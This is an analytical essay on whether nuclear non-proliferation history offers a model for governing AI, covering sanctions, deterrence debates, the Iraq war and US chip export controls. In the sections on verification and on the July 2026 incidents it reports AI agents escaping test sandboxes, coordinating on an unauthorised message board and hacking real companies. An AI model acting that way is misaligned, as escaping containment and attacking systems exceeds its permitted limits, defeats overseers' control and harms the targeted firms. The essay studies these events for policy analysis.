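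By Miller's count, sanctions ended only three of 22 weapons programmes that were already under way. Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's book in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, argues that this count understates the effect of sanctions because it omits governments that never started a programme because they depended on the United States and expected punishment. Governments that start anyway have usually decided that they can bear the sanctions. Once a programme is under way, sanctions therefore work mainly on governments that misjudged the risk, such as South Korea and Taiwan, which started their programmes before the sanctions laws existed.

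In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had kept states that depended heavily on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The states that did start them were "insulated, inward-looking regimes" with less to lose. In his later book, the pattern holds after he controls for NPT membership, which suggests that sanctions had an effect separate from the treaty's.

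Fuhrmann doubts that the statistics can fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the 1976 change Miller emphasises. Miller compares the years before and after 1976, but the treaty had already changed the rules in 1970, even for states that had not joined. In data that end in 2000, only about seven years distinguish a change in 1970 from one in 1976. South Korea and Pakistan both started programmes during those years, which favours Miller's explanation, though neither had ratified the treaty at the time. Julia Macdonald adds in the same roundtable that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s, so a shortage of suppliers may account for some of the decline.

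Alliances and domestic politics also affect whether states seek nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) found that states were more likely to seek the bomb if they lacked a great power's protection, faced a threatening environment, or were less integrated into the world economy. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) attributes the economic pattern to domestic politics, arguing that leaders whose supporters depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from a weapons programme than leaders who keep their economies closed. Cost is a weaker explanation, since Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb while much richer countries chose not to.

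It may be impossible to give each of these causes a percentage of the effect. A programme might stop only if inspectors expose it and a patron then threatens to withdraw support. The whole effect would then depend on both, because the patron would not learn of the programme without the inspectors, and exposure would have no consequences without the patron. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty works partly in this way, because it defines a violation and so makes broad international sanctions easier to justify.

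The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but much of its effect depended on American power. This fits poorly with the common-security account, in which states abstain because their neighbours do, not because they fear losing American aid. A state can have both reasons, however.

The account also assumes that when one state gets nuclear weapons, others follow. Andrew Coe, in the roundtable, doubts that such domino effects are large, because the United States stopped most other states from getting the bomb even after China, Israel and India had it. Miller has argued elsewhere that the fear of domino effects helped prevent them by prompting policies to stop the spread. Both may be right about different countries. But if domino effects occur only when nobody intervenes, reassurance alone would not have been enough.

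### Would more nuclear states have meant fewer wars?

Waltz set out his case for the spread of nuclear weapons in 1981. He argued that wars often start because a government thinks it can win without losing too much, and that this is easy to misjudge. A government facing a nuclear-armed enemy only has to see that a few warheads might survive its attack and destroy its cities. A small, well-hidden force is therefore enough to deter, and a weak state has as much reason for caution as a superpower. Waltz wanted the bomb to spread slowly, so that states had time to adjust.

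Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in a book that he and Waltz published together in 1995. Waltz writes about states that weigh risks and benefits, but military organisations handle the weapons, and they have habits and interests of their own. Sagan argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to think war inevitable and to favour striking first. Some American commanders urged preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Sagan adds that military routines can leave weapons exposed to attack, and that complex organisations have accidents however hard they try to prevent them.

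One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

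Waltz could answer that none of these accidents led to war, and that a new nuclear state can control a few weapons more easily than the United States could control thousands. Sagan replies that new nuclear states may have weaker civilian control and less money for safety devices, and that they would have only minutes to check whether a warning of a neighbour's missile was false.

The two arguments concern different quantities. Suppose two rivals without the bomb have a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 200,000 people, an average of 4,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, or 1,000 deaths a year, but add a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 50 million, or 25,000 deaths a year. War would be much rarer, as Waltz expects, but expected deaths would be more than six times as high. With these invented figures,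 the bomb saves lives only if the yearly chance of nuclear war stays below 0.006 per cent, about once in 17,000 years.

Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war, and the fact that none has happened since 1945 is only weak evidence about it. Even if the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years would be about 45 per cent.

The evidence on ordinary wars does not clearly support Waltz either. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, 2015) found that two nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight each other than other pairs are. There have been very few such pairs, so the study could have missed a real effect. India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. India did not send its troops across the line dividing Kashmir,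 which fits Waltz's claim that the bomb makes states careful. But Pakistan's army had started the war by sending soldiers over that line, perhaps because it expected its new weapons to limit India's response.

If Waltz is right, the premise of the common-security account is false, although governments could still have signed the treaty because they believed it. Sagan's argument supports the premise, but it also applies to states that already have the bomb. Much of his evidence concerns American forces, so a treaty meant to prevent accidents should restrain existing arsenals as well as new ones.

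### Did the order move war to poorer countries?

Hunt accepts that nuclear deterrence helped keep the great powers from fighting one another. But he points out that while North America and Europe enjoyed what historians call the Long Peace, civil wars, proxy wars and territorial disputes continued in Asia, the Middle East and other regions outside the nuclear club. He concludes that the non-proliferation regime largely achieved its main goal, but "at the cost of displacing violence from the developed to the developing worlds".

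Hunt has two explanations for this. The first comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that a nuclear stalemate may make smaller conflicts more likely, because each side expects the other to avoid escalation. The second is a legal change that Hunt traces to the Security Council resolution that accompanied the treaty. He found a March 1968 note in which French foreign ministry lawyers noticed that the resolution ranked nuclear aggression above other kinds and brought a vague idea of "menace" into international law. Hunt thinks the fight against proliferation later became one of the chief exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on wars of aggression.

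Displacement is hard to prove, and Hunt himself describes a correlation between peace inside the club and war outside it. The wars in Korea and Indochina began long before the treaty, and many later conflicts grew out of the end of colonial rule. A stalemate between the superpowers may have encouraged them to fight through others, but that stalemate would have existed without the NPT. Hunt also notes that many smaller states supported the treaty because it would restrain stronger neighbours, so they apparently expected it to make them more secure.

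#### Iraq in 2003

The Iraq war is a better test of Hunt's legal argument, because the United States and Britain justified it largely by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after 1991 but left in December 1998. They returned in November 2002 under a unanimous Security Council resolution. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators confirmed in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991. By then Iraq was in a conflict that would kill well over 100,000 civilians.

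Hunt is right that non-proliferation provided a justification for the Iraq war. The Bush administration had other motives, including removing Saddam Hussein and showing American strength after the attacks of September 2001, but it would have struggled to win support at home without accusing Iraq of pursuing nuclear weapons. Its legal case rested on Security Council resolutions about Iraq rather than on the NPT. France, Russia and China, three of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, opposed the invasion, so the five were not acting together to protect their privilege.

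The inspections also worked. They had disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, and in 2003 they produced correct evidence against the case for war, but the US government chose not to rely on it. For the common-security account, this means that inspections can reassure governments willing to believe the findings but cannot restrain a great power that has decided to attack. Any estimate of the policy's harms should also include deaths in a war fought in the name of non-proliferation.

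Such a war can also change what other governments want. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, as American forces gathered around Iraq, though its dispute with Washington had begun earlier. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme that December, and American officials credited the invasion of Iraq. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya open to attack.

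## Does AI meet the conditions that made nuclear controls work?

The United States and the Soviet Union could work together to deny other states nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can count, and nobody can copy a finished one. Few states could build a bomb, testing one revealed that they had it, and governments rather than companies owned the weapons. Most countries could manage without nuclear power. Both superpowers also feared an unintended nuclear war. Without these conditions, coercing the holdouts would have taken more effort than the two rivals were likely to share.

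Leaders of AI companies often compare their technology to nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI refers to the IAEA when people ask him how to regulate AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Three recent critiques reject the comparison or argue for limiting it. The first is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology. The second is a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian. The third is *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), by Rebecca Gibbons, who had earlier written a book on American leadership of the non-proliferation regime.

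### Can governments count chips as they count uranium?

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Horowitz and Kahn agree that very few companies control the production of these chips. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

But Horowitz and Kahn regard the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They doubt this holds for chips. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, and a ban on sales gives Chinese companies a commercial reason to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn therefore expect the present concentration to be temporary.

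Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware. Suppose a treaty forbids training with more than 50,000 chips, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After three years, 10,000 chips would do the work that once took 80,000, so a developer could use a fifth of the permitted chips to do training the treaty was meant to prevent. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem. The IAEA still uses its 1970s assumption that 8 kilograms of plutonium are enough for one bomb.

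*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, sets out the reply from those who want to control compute. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips in a way they cannot control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation that would help an inspector find them. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements, thinks AI agreements could become about as manageable to verify if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

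Chips therefore meet the condition for now, but less well than uranium does. Governments could count them at the few factories that make them. Finding those already sold is much harder, and a limit on their number would need regular tightening.

### What would a violation look like?

A nuclear test shakes the ground, and monitoring stations abroad can detect it. It also marks a clear change in a state's position. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a state either has the bomb or does not, and that even a crude one changes how other states treat it. AI, like engines or aircraft, becomes more valuable by degrees. A treaty would have to set a line somewhere along that scale, and governments would argue about where to draw it and who had crossed it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might give its first owner a lasting advantage and so create a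 real threshold, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Even developers can miss what their own systems do. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder describes how Anthropic found in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment three times and attacked real companies. Anthropic learned this only because it searched its logs after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape. An outside inspector would have had less access than Anthropic's own staff.

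A treaty could instead limit large training runs, which are easier to see than a model's behaviour. The data centres that train frontier models use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites. But analysts cannot tell from a satellite image what the chips are computing, just as they could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. Hatz found that verification was the dominant concern in proposals for AI treaties and institutions. Alan Hickey, whose work she reviewed, concludes from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that inspectors need some technical feature that separates permitted systems from forbidden ones. Nobody has found one for AI models, since a model that can repair faulty software can usually find ways to attack it.

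### How far behind are the followers?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain did so after seven. The leading AI companies are nearly all American or Chinese, which ought to make collusion easier, since only two governments would have to agree. But some companies publish the trained parameters of their models, so other countries can obtain a model close to the frontier without being able to build one.

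Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka both measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. Raschka does so in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking skills and for visual reasoning, which the institute tested with photographs of furniture assembly.

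| What was measured | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI, earlier estimate) | Before May 2026 | 3 months on average |
| General capability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
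| Amazon's Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |

These figures may be too low. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared public and private test results and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. However, according to the post, private tests can overstate the gap because testers sometimes access open-weight models through outside services that degrade their performance.

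Eight months is still very short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs. The lag in cyber capability matters most for controls, because hacking is one of the main dangers they would address. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. If a government restricts a closed model because of its hacking skills, and the lag stays the same, anyone with enough hardware can download a model with comparable skills about half a year later. Defenders could use that time to repair software. But pressure of the kind Washington put on Taiwan would be too slow, because it took more than a decade to end the weapons programme there.

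The research firm RedMonk finds that nearly all the largest and strongest open-weight models are Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Beijing supports several of their makers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Under the NPT, most of the burden fell on states that promised not to build weapons, but the most important promise for AI would be the one nuclear-armed states made in Article I, not to transfer them, since publishing a model's parameters transfers it to everyone. To make that promise, China would have to abandon a policy that wins it customers and influence. Washington made a smaller sacrifice of this kind when it gave up the Multilateral Force.

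A short lag also reduces what denial can achieve. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if open models are good enough for most business, crime and routine military work, states will have less need for large stocks of restricted chips. Controls would then deny states only the advantage of the best model over a good one. That advantage may not matter to an army planning its supplies, but it may matter to a hacker attacking well-defended systems.

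### Who decides what to release?

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still hold them all. In 1946 the US Congress made the government the sole owner of fissile material. Private companies develop frontier AI, in competition with one another and faster than governments have regulated it. The *Foreign Affairs* article counts this among the main reasons AI will be harder to govern.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In both cases, one person can make a decision that affects millions. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer mainly to investors. She notes that Amodei himself has asked for the government to have the power to stop the release of risky models.

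Government control would not always make AI developers more cautious. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its objections to certain uses of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts held the designation unlawful. In that dispute the company wanted tighter limits than the government did, so nationalising it might have loosened them. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish. The purchase would put one developer under public control, but not its American and Chinese competitors.

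Private ownership is a weaker objection to the nuclear analogy if AI is compared with nuclear power stations. Private utilities run many reactors under licence, and a regulator can shut them down. Several works in Hatz's review use this licensing system as their model. Akash Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to show, as reactor operators must, that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold before they may proceed. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear strategy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. A government that cannot enforce a limit on its own companies has little to offer a rival in exchange for the same limit.

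### Copies and customers

The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Gibbons applies this standard to AI and finds that the companies' business model works against it, because they make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. They have taken some precautions, such as first giving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations so that they could repair security flaws. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article that finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of that article, describes the practical difficulty that people can copy, move and adapt a model.

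Soviet spies also stole nuclear secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes in a work that Hatz reviews. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research in the belief that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. But the Soviets still needed plutonium to build a bomb from a stolen design, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product. Rivals may not need to steal the parameters if they can train their own model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this without authorisation.

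A copied model still needs hardware to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too large for ordinary users to run on their own machines, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. This gives some support to the case for controlling chips, because limits on compute would also limit how much anyone could do with a leaked model. These limits would not stop a small group from running one copy of a smaller model.

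AI's civilian value makes any such limit economically costly. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most governments could accept restrictions on it without much loss, but AI is useful in almost every industry. @IT reports that on OpenRouter, a service through which companies can choose among many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers look for low prices, so the figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, but it shows how quickly businesses adopt a cheap model that is good enough.

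Companies also defend their access to open models. When the White House suggested later that month that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Open models can also be used for defense. After a cyberattack, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The nuclear powers faced no comparable lobby when they restricted the sale of plutonium plants, though exporters in France and West Germany resisted.

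### What a limited analogy can still do

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments should drop the nuclear model and improve the institutions that already deal with particular uses of technology. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications, and the law of the sea. They write that AI is "not a weapon at all" and argue that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from more practical work.

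Their alternatives suit problems in which most parties gain from a common standard. For example, an airline that ignores the rules loses access to foreign airports. These bodies are less useful against a government that would gain by secretly breaking a rule, which is the problem safeguards exist to address. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI will become. Horowitz and Kahn stated that AI is not a weapon, but a year later models under test attacked real companies without being told to. Their statement is harder to defend now, although most uses of AI remain peaceful.

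The *Foreign Affairs* article also argues that the analogy gives treaties and inspectors too much credit for results that owed more to superpower pressure, high costs and luck. Its examples of luck include a Soviet submarine that nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. The article still treats nuclear history as a useful starting point, but not as a ready-made design.

Hatz defends the analogy on narrower grounds. She found that researchers apply nuclear history to four subjects: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others look for mistakes to avoid. Others use the history to make ambitious proposals respectable, since governments seriously discussed international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946. Most do not propose copying a nuclear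 institution, and none of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely. Even the fact that a nuclear policy would fail for AI can be informative.

The search for mistakes to avoid is the strongest of the three. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not think an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead, and this warning applies to any technology. The appeal to ambition is weaker because the 1946 proposals failed, and an idea is not workable just because governments once discussed it. Hatz's selection may also make the analogy look stronger than it is. She included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI, and people who think the comparison is worthless seldom write such works.

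### Do the break-ins of 2026 give the rivals a common interest?

Fear of an unintended war did more than any other condition to bring Washington and Moscow together. The events of July 2026 might have given Washington and Beijing a similar fear. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks, the agents built an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then used a security flaw to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information for their task. Google and Meta have also reported models that left their test environments.

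Whether such events encourage restraint depends on how they change each government's calculation. Suppose two powers can either race or hold back. A power that races alone gains 8, and the other loses 8. If both race, neither gains an advantage. In a disaster, each would lose 100. The chances in the table are invented.

| | Small danger | Greater danger from any race | Greater danger only if both race |
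|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if one races | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Chance of disaster if both race | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Score for racing while the other holds back | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 9 = −1 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Score for holding back while the other does too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for racing while the other races | −10 | −15 | −15 |
| Score for holding back while the other races | −8 − 6 = −14 | −8 − 9 = −17 | −8 − 6 = −14 |
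| Best reply if the other holds back | Race | Hold back | Race |
| Best reply if the other races | Race | Race | Hold back |

When the danger is small, the powers face a prisoner's dilemma, and each would take advantage of the other's restraint. If any race is dangerous enough, each prefers to hold back as long as it can be sure that the other will too, and good inspection could support an agreement. In the last column the powers are playing chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks this game fits the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma. Each side would again take advantage of the other's restraint, and each government has a reason to look too reckless to give way.

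The break-ins fit the middle column best, because each came from one company's tests and needed no rival to set it off. They could therefore have created a common interest, but they may not have been enough. An agent that escapes and hacks a company is both dangerous and good at hacking, so a government may conclude that the risk is higher but also that the lead is worth more. If the value of racing alone rises from 8 to 10 in the middle column, racing alone scores 1, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The false alarms of the Cold War, such as the sabotage alarm that a bear set off at Duluth, did not have this effect because they did not reveal a new weapon.

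The victims were also companies, and the damage was limited, whereas a nuclear war started by accident in either superpower would have destroyed both. The *Foreign Affairs* article doubts that incidents so remote from most people's lives can sustain political pressure for oversight, and notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. A Chinese official could reasonably read the July reports as evidence of poor security at American companies, which those companies can correct by themselves. Gibbons's first remedy, stricter sandboxes, needs no foreign agreement. A rival's cooperation matters much more for her others, delaying the release of more capable models and limiting AI that improves itself, because they would reduce a company's lead.

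Public positions since July suggest that fear of losing the race is still stronger. Kluth quotes Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and thinks that Beijing cannot slow down while it is slightly behind. Daalder sees the same reasoning in the companies and in Washington, where officials assume that China will not match any American restraint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. In the table's terms, they think the advantage is large. Their case is weaker if the advantage lasts only as long as China's current lag of a few months, though that could be long enough to decide a crisis.

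In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow point, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials who worked on arms control, presents this as only a starting point. Neither leader gave up anything he was known to want, and the statement includes no way to check compliance.

Exchanging safety methods might be a more useful next step, though the nuclear record is mixed. In a study summarised by Hatz, Jeffrey Ding found that simple measures were easier to share than complex ones in American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Explaining a complex safeguard can expose how the protected system works, so it requires trust. An AI company could warn a foreign competitor about the kind of flaw its agents exploited without revealing much about its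 models, but helping that competitor build a secure sandbox would reveal more. Better safety could also speed up the race. In a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, investing in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and the danger is particularly great when the competitors are closely matched.

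## Do today's controls on AI chips and models hold rivals back?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it briefly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Both measures were export controls, which are national rules that forbid selling a technology abroad or require a license to do so. The United States did not need any other government's agreement to impose them, so they are good evidence of what a leading state does when it can write the rules alone. The chip controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese companies. But the United States has loosened them several times for financial or diplomatic reasons, and Chinese models remain only months behind American ones.

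### The rules of 2022 and their stated aims

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for selling China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and supercomputer parts. It also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so that a Taiwanese manufacturer could not fill the gap. BIS said that China used such chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

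The military aims are compatible with a concern for security, at least among countries that fear China. Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible is about rank. A government worried only about certain dangerous uses could set a fixed limit and stop there, but one that wants the largest possible lead has no point at which to stop. The rules also don't limit what American companies may build with the same chips.

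Allies could still buy chips but had to give up some sales. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted their exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. That November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement to companies abroad with a Chinese parent. The requirement has outlasted later changes of policy, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026). In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for these licences.

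### The three tiers of the Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. Most other countries received a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each until 2027, and could get more by accepting security conditions. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the criteria for reviewing a sale, which included the sensitivity of the destination and the amount of computing power.

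The rule also covered the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. An Nvidia H100 chip might sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would reach the threshold in a little over three months. Open-weight models were exempt, so a company could publish a model for everyone, including China, but needed permission to send the weights of a comparable closed model to many countries.

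The Diffusion rule resembled the NPT more than any other American control on AI has. It divided states into tiers and offered the lower ones civilian technology in return for safeguards. But the states in the lower tiers had not negotiated it, and the top tier accepted no duty like Article VI. The NPT also asked two American allies, West Germany and Japan, to renounce the bomb, while the Diffusion rule let Germany and Japan build whatever AI they liked.

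Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, were only in the middle tier, as were Israel and Switzerland. On the day the rule was announced, two European commissioners objected that it split the EU's single market, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland also protested. Like India with the nuclear order, these governments wanted a better place in the hierarchy and did not object to hierarchy as such.

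In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Dodge and Hochberg note, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That same week Donald Trump was in the Gulf, promoting AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had been in the middle tier. The administration thus abandoned the three-tier system for commercial and diplomatic reasons before it had restrained anyone.

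### Selling chips to the rival

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed twice in 2025. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and allowed them again three months later. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the export limits. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He added that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

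Lutnick's second argument is partly persuasive, because a complete ban could push Chinese companies to make their own chips and so shorten the American lead, as Horowitz and Kahn expect. But it is about keeping a market and keeping a rival dependent, not about danger, and taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip any safer.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The decision followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. From 15 January 2026 BIS judged each application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Under the official text in the Federal Register, sellers must show that exports will not delay American customers, and buyers must screen anyone who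 uses the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through the United States for testing, where they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

One condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. If Americans buy a million H200s, China may buy 500,000. China's permitted computing power therefore grows with America's, whereas a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would be a fixed number.

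In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approval for more than 879,000. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Mast stressed that the Pentagon lists such buyers as Chinese military companies. Eastland and Ford point out that only Tencent was formally on the list when officials approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn that list, and restored them in June.

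Export approvals do not always lead to deliveries. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that it made only limited shipments and has since stopped them. BIS defends its record by pointing to the extra security conditions in the January rule. But three unnamed people told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

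### The rule of November 2026 and its effects

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Days earlier, Huang had stepped down amid allegations about his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, so Washington was also under political pressure to act.

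Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At the training speed assumed above, that many would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

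The low threshold covers a lot of ordinary business computing as well as frontier model training. BIS can reply that a higher one would let a company assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, and that hackers can do harm with far fewer chips than a training run needs. But by May, BIS had approved the sale to Chinese companies of over a thousand times as many chips as the threshold, a mix of H200s and comparable AMD chips, all at least as fast as H100s.

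The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its text says that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. American owners may be less likely to pass chips on to China, but the exception also gives them a commercial advantage. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion rule, which Washington had abandoned eighteen months earlier.

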